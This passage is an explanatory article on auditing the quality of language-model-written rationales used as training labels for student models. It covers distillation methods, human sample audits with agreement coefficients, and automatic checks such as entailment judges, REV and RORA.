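# Quality audits of LLM-generated rationales used as training labels

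## How model-written rationales become training labels

A rationale is a text that gives reasons for a label or an answer. Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples that pair an input with a correct label, such as an online comment with the label "hateful" or a question with its right answer. In the early 2020s, researchers began to add a short rationale from a large language model (the *teacher*) to each example and to train a smaller model (the *student*) on the labels and rationales together. A chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes to reach an answer, counts as a rationale when it is used as training text.

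Model-written rationales are attractive as training labels because they can help a cheap model perform like an expensive one. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) reported that a student with 770 million parameters beat its 540-billion-parameter teacher on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The student needed only 80% of the available examples, while a model of the same size trained on labels alone struggled to match the teacher even with all of them. They suggest that rationales carry task knowledge, such as how to compute the area of a room, that a small model could otherwise learn only from a great many examples. They left the effect of rationale quality on the result to future work. Quality audits take up that question by having people rate a sample of the rationales or a program test the whole set.

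### From human to model authors

People wrote the first rationale datasets, and the effort involved depended on what they had to produce. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) describe a 2007 study in which highlighting the telling phrases in film reviews doubled annotation time. In their own experiment, experienced crowdworkers took an average of 29 seconds to judge a web page and copy out a supporting excerpt, compared with 27 seconds without the excerpt. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) point out that free-text explanations, which annotators must compose rather than copy, are difficult and expensive to collect.

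Collecting rationales quickly also produced poor text. The standard example is CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), a set of explanations for the multiple-choice questions of the CommonsenseQA dataset. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) showed one crowdworker per question the right answer and asked for an explanation of it. A web form rejected explanations of fewer than four words and ones that only copied the question or an option, but it accepted one that read, in full, "This word is most relevant". In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted the 1,221 rationales of the development set by hand and found that 88.45% added no background knowledge. About half of those (44.80% of the set) also gave the answer away.

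In a study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, crowdworkers preferred explanations from GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, to the human-written ones in CoS-E by 44.8% to 20.3%, with the rest ties. However, they preferred explanations from two more carefully made human datasets to GPT-3's. The result against CoS-E reflects the weakness of that dataset as much as the strength of the model. It still made model-written rationales a serious option, because a model can explain thousands of items cheaply.

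### One item through the pipeline

In an invented item from a moderation dataset, the input is the comment "Don't rent to immigrants. They wreck every flat they get." Human annotators labeled it "hateful" under a site rule that forbids calls to exclude people because of their origin.

The developer first writes a prompt for the teacher model. In the method of Hsieh and colleagues, the prompt contains about ten examples, each with an input, a human-written rationale, and a label. The new input comes last, and the teacher continues the pattern by writing a rationale and a label for it.

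The items are next filtered, usually with the answer-match filter. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes this filter, which keeps an item only if the teacher's label matches the known one. If the teacher calls the comment "not hateful", the item is removed from the training set. The moderation pipeline in *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models* (2023) instead keeps such items but trains the student only on the human label. Where no human labels exist, the same pipeline treats the teacher's label and rationale as correct, with no known label to check them against.

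The last step is fine-tuning, which adjusts the student's parameters so that, given the comment, the student is more likely to output the stored label and rationale.

An answer-match filter checks only the final label, so it keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples from CommonsenseQA. When asked what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel runs home, the model wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". Blind guessing is right about a fifth of the time with five options, but half the time with two equally common labels, as a moderation dataset might have. *STaR* warns that binary decisions yield many poor rationales.

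### Rationales written with and without the label

In the pipeline above the teacher works without sight of the label, and its rationales are *label-free*. The weakness of this arrangement is that hard items, which the teacher gets wrong, never reach the student. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) was an early and influential answer to the problem. Teacher and student there are the same model, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, which learns from its own output in a loop:

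1. GPT-J sees ten worked examples and then writes a rationale and an answer for each training question.
2. The program keeps every rationale that ends in the right answer.
3. For each failure, the program marks the right answer in the prompt as a hint and asks again. It keeps the new rationale if it ends in that answer, and stores it without the hint, as though the model had needed no help.
4. The original GPT-J trains on everything kept, and the improved model starts the next round.

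The rationales from step 3 are *label-conditioned*. In the notation of Zelikman and colleagues, the first pass draws a rationale *r* from p(*r* | *x*), where *x* is the question, and the hinted pass draws it from p(*r* | *x*, *y*), where *y* is the answer. In the hinted pass, the teacher can therefore reason backwards from the answer. For example, if the teacher had first labeled the rental comment harmless, the second prompt would mark "hateful" as correct and include an instruction to explain why.

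On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J reached 60.0% accuracy after training on answers alone, 68.8% after training only on rationales written without the label, and 72.5% when rationales written with the label as a hint were added. The hints helped raise the share of questions used in training from 69.7% to 86.7%. On grade-school mathematics, they barely changed accuracy (10.1% without, 10.7% with). Other researchers skip the first pass without labels and show the teacher the label for every item. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this because their raters tended to score explanations lower when they disagreed with the label. Researchers disagree about whether seeing the label makes the teacher's rationales worse.

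### Three training formats

The same comment, label and rationale can be used to train a student model in three ways, which differ in what the model must output when deployed.

| Format | Training target for the rental comment | Needed from the student in use |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale-first | One text: the rationale, then "hateful" | The whole rationale, before any label appears |
| Label-first | One text: "hateful", then the rationale | The label; generation can stop there |
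| Separate losses | Two texts: "hateful" for a label request, the rationale for a rationale request | The label, unless someone asks for the rationale |

Separate losses are the invention of Hsieh and colleagues. A prefix on the input tells the student which of the two texts to write, and training minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = label loss + λ × rationale loss

Each loss measures how improbable the stored text is under the student model, and λ sets the weight of the rationale loss. On ANLI, a student with 220 million parameters scored 43.58% when trained on labels alone, 43.50% when trained on a single target containing the rationale followed by the label, and 49.58% when trained with separate losses for the two.

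In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three small students on three question sets, and putting the label before the rationale beat the reverse order in all nine pairings. GPT-2's score on CommonsenseQA rose from 63.11% without rationales to 67.20% with the rationale first and 70.92% with the label first. These students had at most about two billion parameters, but newer work has also found problems with rationale-first training. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), it did worse than training on the label alone. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that fine-tuning recent Qwen2.5 models on a teacher's rationales usually lowered their scores in mathematics. They also chose tasks on which the students had a lot left to learn, and fine-tuning helped on most of those.

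The format also affects how much harm a bad rationale can do. A rationale-first student generates its rationale before its label, so false reasoning learned in training can lead to wrong labels. In the other two formats, rationales influence the student only during training, and its users may never see one.

### Five qualities of a rationale

An auditor may judge a rationale by any of five criteria. *Label support* is whether the rationale argues for its label, whether or not that label is right. *Correctness* is whether its statements are true and its inferences valid. *Grounding* is whether it uses only evidence in the input. *Plausibility* is whether a reader finds it convincing, and *faithfulness* is whether it reflects what led the model to its answer. The last two definitions follow *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which criticizes researchers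 for often conflating the two.

Here are four rationales that a teacher might attach to the rental comment, all stored with the label "hateful".

| Rationale | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| **Sound.** "The comment urges landlords to turn people away because they are immigrants. That is a call to exclude a group because of its origin." | Nothing that a reader can see |
| **Vacuous.** "This comment about immigrants is hateful because it expresses hatred of immigrants." | Label support, since it repeats the label and gives no reason; plausibility too, for an attentive reader |
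| **Invented fact.** "The site has suspended this writer twice for attacks on foreigners, and now he urges landlords to refuse immigrants, so the comment is hateful." | Grounding; correctness too, as the suspensions never happened |
| **Opposite label.** "The comment raises a landlord's ordinary worry about damage. It contains no slur and no threat, so it is acceptable criticism." | Label support; correctness too, since under the site's rule the conclusion does not follow |

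An automatic check that only predicts the label from the rationale's text will pass the vacuous rationale, because it contains the word "hateful". The rationale with the invented suspensions supports its label and reads well, so an auditor who does not go back to the comment has no reason to reject it. If the suspensions had been real, the rationale would be correct but still ungrounded, and the student model would learn to cite a history that its input does not contain.

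The last rationale shows that a rationale can support its label without being correct. If the annotators had mistakenly marked the comment "not hateful", the same text would support its label perfectly and still be just as wrong. Mismatches between argument and label do occur in practice. One STaR output contains the argument that people can wait for flights at an airport, followed by the answer "train station".

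The table's right-hand column omits faithfulness because nobody can judge it by reading a rationale. Suppose two teacher models both write the sound rationale, word for word. One labelled the comment "hateful" because of the call to refuse tenants, while the other gives that label to nearly any comment containing the word "immigrants". Only the first model's rationale is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) write in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* that a model's dependence on its written reasoning "cannot be read off transcripts alone". To test for it, one has to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

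Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, estimated how much each step of a model's reasoning changed the probability of its final answer by having the model finish the solution many times from each point. In two steps of one geometry problem, the model said in similar words that it would look for errors. One step left the probability unchanged, and the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text did better than chance, but the best scored about a ninth of the estimated ceiling on the main test set.

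Unfaithfulness may be a less serious flaw in a training set than it seems, because the student learns from the text, and a sound argument is sound whatever process produced it. It becomes a problem when someone treats the rationales as a record of how the teacher decides, or expects the student's own rationales to reveal how the student decides.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

The other four qualities are open to human judgement, and judgements differ. Auditors therefore give the same rationales to two or more annotators and report an agreement coefficient, a number for how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. The commonest for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

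kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose annotators A and B each judge whether 100 rationales support their labels.

| | B: supports | B: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: supports** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **A: does not** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 rationales, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each answers "supports" half the time. If they answered independently at those rates, they would both say "supports" on a quarter of the items and both say "does not" on another quarter, which makes chance agreement 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The table is deliberately balanced because kappa can mislead when nearly all the items get the same answer.

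Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, to items that some annotators skipped, and to scales such as a rating from 1 to 5, where a one-point gap counts as a smaller disagreement than a four-point gap. When Wiegreffe and colleagues had three annotators per item compare GPT-3's explanations with human ones, alpha ranged from 0.2 to 0.5.

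## The case for auditing a sample with human annotators

Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*, trained small student models to explain predictions about loan applicants and hospital patients, using rationales from a larger teacher model that had seen the correct labels. They warn that such a teacher may still make "subtle logical leaps" or offer unsupported justifications, and that the student may learn any faults that go undetected.

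Supporters of human audits want people to check rationales because judging a reason requires understanding it. A simple program can confirm that a rationale is long enough and ends in the right label, but it cannot determine whether "They wreck every flat they get" is a complaint about damage or a slur on a whole group, or whether the difference matters under the site's rule. A language model can attempt that judgment, but developers who use one as a judge commonly compare its ratings with human ones before they trust it, so human ratings remain the standard.

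Human annotators can audit a sample when reading every rationale would cost too much. If a program picks the items at random, the share of bad rationales in the sample estimates the share in the whole set. Suppose a moderation dataset has 20,000 items like the rental comment, and raters reject 12 of 200 sampled rationales. The best estimate is that 6% of the set, or about 1,200 rationales, are bad, give or take a few percentage points. That margin depends mostly on how many items people read and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so 200 readings would give almost the same precision for two million items.

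Agreement between annotators matters because one reader's verdicts could be a matter of taste. If several people apply the same written rubric independently and their agreement coefficient is high, they evidently understand the rubric in much the same way, and a newcomer could probably apply it with similar results. Agreement does not prove the verdicts right, since raters can share a mistake, but without it there is no common standard for judging whether a verdict is right.

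### From the sample to the repair

The sample should come from the items that the student will train on, after any answer-match filter has run. Plain random sampling can miss a small category, so an auditor may stratify the sample by drawing a set number of items from each category. *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) stratified its weekly checks by problem type, difficulty and source. It is a test set of more than 1,000 olympiad problems in science and mathematics, with rationales that a model drafted and people corrected. An audit can also begin before the dataset is complete. *HateMirage* (Kasu, Biradar and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to explain 4,530 online comments that spread hatred through debunked rumors. Reviewers read a random 10–15% of each batch, which let them correct the process while it was still running.

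The rubric has a question for each quality a rationale should have. For the moderation dataset, annotators might check whether the rationale gives a reason beyond repeating the label, whether everything it mentions appears in the comment or the site's rule, and whether its conclusion follows. They need to answer these questions separately because the rationale with the invented suspensions would pass the first and fail the second.

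If raters score on a scale, each point needs a description. The rubric in *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLMs-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification* (2025) includes examples. A rationale scores 1 out of 5 for logical consistency if it places an invention in hardware circuits and later calls it purely software, and 3 if its emphasis only shifts from classification algorithms to preprocessing.

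Annotators agree more on some questions than on others. In *RFEval* (2026), a study of reasoning by language models, agreement between human annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.921 on which answer the reasoning supported, but 0.700 on whether it contained a flaw. A pilot can reveal questions that annotators can't answer consistently. For *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), three trained graduate students judged a model's rationales for its estimates of patients' post-traumatic stress. The researchers dropped a question on whether each claim overstated or understated the severity because agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.038, about the level expected by chance.

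Raters also have to know enough to recognize a fault. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) used students with extensive knowledge of language processing, on the view that anonymous crowdworkers could not do the work well. Chen and colleagues wanted annotators with competition experience and training to at least bronze-medal level. Candidates read a tutorial and had to match an expert's answers on at least 80% of a 30-item test.

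Each rater then works alone, with the comment, the rule and the label next to the rationale. The auditor computes agreement for each question before anyone discusses the items, because a coefficient computed afterwards would partly reflect the discussion. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everything passes. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of judgments, but their kappa was only 0.067.

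Auditors must then decide how to handle items on which raters disagree. In OMIBench, a senior expert made a binding decision when scores differed by two points on a five-point scale or raters contradicted each other about whether a solution was valid. Kasu and colleagues' two reviewers discussed their disagreements. For the questions about people's feelings in *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026), most disagreements concerned scenes that could justify more than one emotion, so Sreedar, Pillay and Patade kept those items and attached confidence scores.

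The last step is to repair or discard the rationales that failed. OMIBench's annotators could make minor edits, revise a rationale substantially or rewrite it from scratch, and were instructed to choose the least intrusive option that gave a good result. This works when people read every item, as they did for OMIBench. In the moderation example, fixing the 12 bad rationales in the sample would leave nearly 1,200 other bad ones in the set. A sample audit improves the whole set only if the auditor finds out what went wrong, changes the prompt or the filter, regenerates the affected rationales and then draws a new sample.

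Sreedar and colleagues did part of such an audit. In 50 of their roughly 3,000 items, they found explanations that used information missing from the scenario, labels that fitted a wrong option equally well, and reasoning that skipped necessary steps. They then revised their prompts and filtering rules.

### The GPT-3 studies of 2021

Wiegreffe and colleagues carried out the most detailed early audit alongside their comparison of GPT-3's explanations with human ones. GPT-3 is now long out of date, but later auditors face the same design choices.

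Researchers drew 250 random items for each of two tasks, and three crowdworkers rated every explanation. The tasks were CommonsenseQA and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Candidates for the rating work first took an exam. In its first run, 17 people scored between 5 and 14 out of 18 against the researchers' own answers, so careful readers did not start with the same idea of a good explanation. The median score, 11, became the pass mark. Raters of the inference task had to pass another exam.

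The researchers showed GPT-3 the dataset's label when it wrote its rationales, so that disputes over the label would not affect the ratings. For the same reason, they showed raters the label, told them to treat it as correct and hid the other answer options. This separates the quality of an argument from that of the label, but the audit therefore cannot catch a wrong label.

In the main questionnaire, raters first read the explanation by itself and judged whether it was factual and grammatical. They then saw the question and answer, and judged whether the explanation added anything new, whether the new material helped to justify the answer, whether there was enough of it, and whether the explanation was acceptable overall. The researchers reworked the questions and the interface three or four times to raise agreement.

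All three raters accepted 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for CommonsenseQA and 31.5% of those for natural language inference. GPT-3 generated these explanations greedily, always choosing the most likely next word. When only two of the three raters had to accept an explanation, the figures rose to 77.9% and 51.0%. Because the pass rate depends so much on the number of votes required, an auditor who reports the rate without that number leaves out important information.

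Wiegreffe and colleagues next sampled four more explanations per item. At least one of the five explanations satisfied all three raters for 79.5% of the CommonsenseQA items and 51.2% of the inference items. They still needed a way to find that explanation without asking people every time.

The researchers trained a filter to predict whether people would accept an explanation. For training data, crowdworkers gave three yes-or-no judgments on each of five explanations for about 1,000 further items per task. A rater took 35 to 39 seconds to judge a set of five and earned 20 cents for it, so the judgments cost roughly $600 per task before platform fees. The researchers then fine-tuned T0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to predict these judgments from the question, label and explanation. The filter scored all five candidates, and they kept the one with the highest score.

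| How the program chose one explanation from five | CommonsenseQA: accepted by all three raters | Inference: accepted by all three raters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| The one GPT-3 rated most probable | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter that saw only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Best possible choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

The filter beat GPT-3's own probabilities by seven or eight points and closed about a quarter to a third of the gap to the best possible choice, but only when its input included the question. On the inference task, the researchers also tested it against the judgments of people who had taken no part in the earlier work, and its score fell only to 35.0%. These results are good evidence for human audits, because a few thousand quick judgments were enough to train a model on a standard that other people partly shared, and the model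 could then apply that standard to any number of rationales.

The filter also changed the explanations themselves. On the 156 CommonsenseQA items where it overruled the greedy choice, average ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 rose from 0.1 to 0.7 for new information and from 0.5 to 0.9 for label support. They fell from 0.8 to 0.7 for factuality and from 1.0 to 0.8 for grammar. A developer who wants true rationales would have to weigh the drop in factuality against the gains in new information and label support.

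The raters agreed much less on the individual questions than the filter's success might suggest. For greedy explanations, alpha on whether the explanation supported the label was 0.45 for CommonsenseQA but 0.04 for inference. On whether the explanation added anything new, it was 0.09 and −0.01. By the auditors' own test, the raters did not share a rubric for these questions, although they did better on overall acceptability (0.28 and 0.52). Even these figures may overstate agreement somewhat, because the researchers replaced the annotations of any rater whose removal substantially improved alpha.

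It is also unclear which qualities led raters to accept an explanation. Their acceptability ratings correlated more strongly with grammar (0.31) than with factuality (0.17), so they may have accepted some explanations that were fluent but wrong. On CommonsenseQA, they found explanations about equally acceptable whether or not GPT-3 could answer the question without help. Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted explanations for human readers and did not train a student model on them, so their results cannot show whether the rationales people accept are the ones that work best as training data.

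### Audits published in 2026

Recent audits use stronger teachers and usually report higher agreement. One audit examined the reasoning used to train AdaGuard, a model from the bank Capital One that checks a user's message against a list of policies. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained the model on reasoning written by Google's Gemma-4-31B. An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scored that reasoning from 1 to 5 on logic, informativeness, two aspects of how it handled the policy, and whether the final verdict was correct. The passing score was 4.

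The researchers asked one human annotator to rescore 100 of these traces and reported results for 82. They compared the annotator's pass-or-fail scores with the judge's using Gwet's AC1, an agreement coefficient that stays high when nearly all items fall into one class and raters seldom differ. AC1 ranged from 0.818 for informativeness to 0.915 for the final verdict, with a mean of 0.862. The annotator and the judge disagreed on 12 of the 82 traces for informativeness and on 6 for the verdict. When the two models swapped roles, the mean AC1 over 99 traces was 0.964.

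These figures show that GPT-OSS-120B passes and fails mostly the same traces as one person. They don't measure whether two people would agree, and Kazemi Rad and colleagues state that they did not study reliability between several annotators.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) audited a simpler kind of rationale, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet highlighted the words that justify a label. The texts came from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, and CoLA, a set of sentences labeled grammatical or not.

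| Rationales | Items checked | Raters | What they judged | Agreement | What happened to failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reasoning (Sreedar and colleagues) | 50 | 2 | Whether label and explanation suit the scenario | Kappa 0.78 | Authors revised prompts and filters; ambiguous items stayed in |
| SST-2 highlights (Mihaila) | 195 | 2 | Whether the highlighted words justify the label | Alpha 0.84 | Not reported |
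| CoLA highlights (Mihaila) | 51 | 2 | The same | Alpha 0.64 | Not reported |
| AdaGuard safety traces (Kazemi Rad and colleagues) | 82 | 1, against an LLM judge | Five criteria, pass or fail | AC1 0.862 on average | Not reported |
| HateMirage explanations (Kasu and colleagues) | 10–15% of each batch | 2 | Factual consistency, coherence, clarity | No coefficient; raters discussed differences | Authors discarded or regenerated them |
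| OMIBench solutions (Chen and colleagues) | All, plus 5% a week again | 2 per item, with a senior expert for disputes | Validity of the solution, clarity of the problem, fit of text and images | Kappa about 0.86 | Annotators revised or rewrote them |
| Post-traumatic stress ratings (*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*) | 359 claims from 50 transcripts | 3 | Grounding; correct inference | Alpha 0.424; 0.575 | None needed, as the study only evaluated the model |

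The coefficients in the table should not be read as a ranking, because they come from different formulas and the questions differ in difficulty. It is easier to judge whether "excellent" in a film review supports the label "positive" than whether a patient's words support a clinical inference. The rationales in the last two rows were not written as training labels, but they are included because the papers describe the checking in unusual detail.

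Mihaila's two raters checked items from the test sets. The roughly 8,400 training items and their rationales went through an answer-match filter and what Mihaila calls "light spot-checking". An audit's results apply only to the set from which its sample came, so Mihaila's alpha of 0.84 is weak evidence about the quality of the training rationales.

In nearly all of these audits, the raters verified finished rationales instead of writing their own. Mihaila describes the test sets in the main text as "independently annotated" by two people, but according to the appendix, they verified Claude's highlights. This affects the measured agreement, because two raters who both leave a reasonable highlight alone will agree with each other even if they would have marked different words on unmarked text. When Mihaila compared Claude's highlights on SST-2 with ones that a person had made from scratch,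 only 58% of the words Claude marked were also in the human version. In HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset where three people marked their own words, alpha was 0.46, though hate speech is also harder to agree on.

Kasu and colleagues checked GPT-4's explanations in HateMirage in two ways. They had people write explanations for 500 comments and used a program to measure how close GPT-4's were in meaning. Of the 500, 208 passed a 90% similarity threshold on whom the comment attacks, but only 7 passed on the writer's intent and none on the comment's likely effect on society. Yet two annotators who rated GPT-4's finished explanations for 100 comments on a scale of 1 to 5 gave average ratings close to 4 for intent and between 3 and 4 for social effect.

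The ratings are not necessarily too generous, because two people can explain the same comment in different but equally valid ways, and a similarity score penalizes the difference. But a rater who accepts an explanation has agreed only that it is reasonable. That may be enough for a training label, provided the rater would have noticed if the explanation were wrong.

HateMirage's regular batch checks are harder to interpret because the reviewers settled their differences by discussion, and the paper gives no agreement coefficient for their initial, separate verdicts. Discussion may well have improved the final explanations, but it leaves no evidence that the two reviewers understood "factual consistency" in the same way before they talked, or that another pair would have kept the same items.

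OMIBench comes closest to the full procedure. Letting a model draft the solutions saved about 60% of the work of writing them by hand, and the paper puts the cost of double review at $5 an item. At that price, a developer could review 200 items for $1,000, while reviewing all 20,000 in the moderation example would cost $100,000.

Chen and colleagues also give a reason to pay for careful human review. They had people check solutions that two strong models, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote for 100 of the problems. The reviewers found logical errors in 46% of the key steps, although the text read fluently.

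## The case for automatic checks that a rationale supports its label

Most of the human audits described above covered no more than a few hundred rationales, and training sets are far larger. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, trained safety classifiers on 127,544 examples whose rationales contain 460,659 reasoning steps. At a minute per example, one person would need more than 2,100 hours to read the whole set. Double review at OMIBench's price of $5 an item would cost about $640,000.

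Supporters of automatic checks want a program to test every rationale. A sample can be used to estimate how many rationales are bad, but it identifies only the bad ones it contains. In the moderation example, the developer could point to only 12 of the roughly 1,200 bad rationales. A program that flagged the others would let the developer delete or regenerate each one. It would also apply the same rule to every item, and the developer could run it again after every change to the prompt.

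These programs mostly test whether a rationale supports its label, which is a narrower question than whether the rationale is good. It is also an easier question, at least for people. Annotators in RFEval agreed more closely on which answer a piece of reasoning supported than on whether it contained a flaw. Mismatches matter because a student model that writes its rationale before its label will learn from them to argue for one label and then output another.

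### The answer-match filter

The answer-match filter takes the least compute of these checks because it needs no second model, but it keeps rationales whose wrong steps happen to end in the right label. More of these get through when there are fewer possible labels. Suppose a teacher reasons soundly on 700 of 1,000 items and labels all of those correctly, but reasons so badly on the other 300 that its labels are no better than random guesses. With two equally common labels, 150 bad rationales pass, which is 18% of the 850 that the filter keeps. With five labels, only 60 pass, or 8% of the 760 kept.

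Automatically checking that a rationale supports its label catches some failures even when the teacher has already seen the label. Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), in *SMARTER*, trained two small models to label social media posts and explain the labels. When they put the correct label in the prompt and asked both models to justify it, the outputs for 42 of 384 posts still contained a conflicting label. The researchers attribute this to behavior learned in earlier training.

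### Entailment checks by a language model

An answer-match filter cannot detect a rationale that defends the rental comment as acceptable criticism and then ends with the label "hateful". An entailment check can, because it tests whether the label follows from the text. Nghiem and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each label and its explanation, and asked for one of four words:

- *entail*, if the explanation supports the label
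- *contradict*, if it argues against the label
- *neutral*, if it is vague, unrelated or gives no clear support
- *undefined*, if the label or the explanation is missing

They ran the check on the explanations their trained models generated for three test sets, not on the training rationales, although the same prompt would work for either. GPT-4o-mini returned "entail" for 96.4% to 99.6% of the pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Contradictions became somewhat more common after one model trained on the other's explanations. For the Llama-based model, they rose from 1.2% to 3.6% on HateXplain.

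The flagged pairs showed patterns that could help a developer make repairs. The Llama model often described offensive sentiments in a post and then labeled the post "normal". The other model tended to give a label at the start and reject it at the end. When sorting implicit hate into six types, both models sometimes used the definition of one type to justify choosing another.

To test the judge, one of the researchers labeled 150 random pairs under the same instructions and agreed with GPT-4o-mini almost perfectly (kappa 0.92). But about 98% of all the pairs were "entail", so a random 150 would contain only three or four with any other label. The result suggests that false alarms are rare, but it gives only a rough idea of how many contradictions the judge misses.

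The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini whether the explanation in each pair that passed fitted the official definition of its label, and at least 96% did. This second check can catch a rationale that argues for "hateful" in an everyday sense that differs from the official definition.

Neither prompt included the post, so GPT-4o-mini could not detect invented evidence in an explanation, regardless of any biases language models have as judges. The rationale with the invented suspensions would pass, because a history of attacks on foreigners supports the label "hateful".

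### Why label recovery rewards vacuous rationales

Label recovery replaces the judge's opinion with a measurement. A model predicts the label from the input alone and then from the input and the rationale together. The score is the gain in log probability:

gain = log p(*y* | *x*, *r*) − log p(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the input, *r* the rationale and *y* the label. A rationale that argues for a different label should lower the probability and get a negative score.

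However, a rationale raises the probability of a label most when it states the label. The predicting model can simply copy the word "hateful" from the vacuous rationale for the rental comment, whereas with the sound one it has to connect the text with the site's rule to reach that label.

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured how much different rationales raised the log probability of the right answer on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human rationale is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. Human rationales raised the log probability by 0.121 on average. Restating the question and its answer as a sentence raised it by 0.505, and "The answer is True" (or its opposite) raised it by 0.673. The last figure is close to ln 2, or 0.693, the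 largest possible gain over a coin flip. A developer who kept the rationales with the highest scores would fill the training set with ones that only state the answer.

### REV and RORA

Two research groups tried to repair label recovery. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, changed the baseline. A program first combines the input and the label into a plain statement *b*, which is itself a vacuous rationale. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, *b* is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model, *g*′, then predicts the label from *b* alone, and another, *g*, predicts it from *b* and the real rationale:

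REV(*x*, *y*, *r*) = log *g*[*r*, *b*](*y*) − log *g*′[*b*](*y*)

The score is positive if the rationale adds information supporting the label beyond the restatement, zero if it adds nothing, and negative if it supports a different label. On CommonsenseQA, REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as crowdworkers did, while two older label-recovery scores did not. The human explanations in CoS-E also scored far below those in a more carefully written dataset for the same questions (0.24 against 0.79), which agrees with what Sun and colleagues had found by hand.

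Jiang and colleagues object that the restatement *b* already contains the label. On a yes-or-no question, *g*′ can often get the answer from *b*, which leaves almost nothing for a good rationale to add. On StrategyQA, the human rationales had an average REV score of −0.038, while the bare answers averaged 0.147.

RORA goes back to the input alone as the baseline and tries to make the predicting model ignore leaked wording:

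1. A very small model learns to predict the label from the rationale's text. It is too weak to follow an argument, so it relies mostly on giveaways. The program marks the words with the most influence on its predictions.
2. A second model fills in the marked words again, once for each possible label, so that the same rationale exists in a version slanted toward each answer.
3. The predicting model trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them.

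The score is the average of log p<sub>Φ</sub>(*y* | *x*, *r*) − log p<sub>Θ</sub>(*y* | *x*), where Φ is the model from step 3 and Θ is a model that receives only the input. On StrategyQA, human rationales scored 0.115, and adding the bare answer to them made little difference (0.119). Restatements scored 0.043 and bare answers 0.038.

The table uses invented probabilities for the rental comment to show how the three scores differ. Each cell gives the predicted probability of "hateful" and the resulting score, calculated with natural logarithms.

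| Method | Baseline | With the sound rationale | With the vacuous rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label recovery | 0.60, from the comment | 0.90, score 0.41 | 0.98, score 0.49 |
| REV | 0.98, from the restatement | 0.99, score 0.01 | 0.98, score 0.00 |
| RORA | 0.60, from the comment | 0.80, score 0.29 | 0.61, score 0.02 |

RORA's averages are more reliable than its scores for single rationales. It ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human raters did, but its correlation with their ratings of individual rationales was only 0.36 (REV's was 0.05). This is a serious weakness in a filter because a filter has to judge each rationale separately. Both methods also require extra model training for each dataset, and REV needs good human rationales to train on. The patent and safety projects described below, from 2025 and 2026, mainly used language-model judges, text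 similarity and simple pattern matching.

### Three trust signals for patents

Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*, combined several checks into one score. Their dataset contains about two million US patents, each of which belongs to one or more of 637 technical classes. A teacher model, Qwen3-30B, assigned the classes and explained its choice in under 60 words. A program then calculated three numbers for each patent:

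- *Self-consistency.* The teacher writes three rationales for the same patent, and the program measures how similar they are in meaning.
- *Class alignment.* The program measures how similar the rationale is to a definition of the assigned class. A rationale about antenna design scores low for the class "digital communication".
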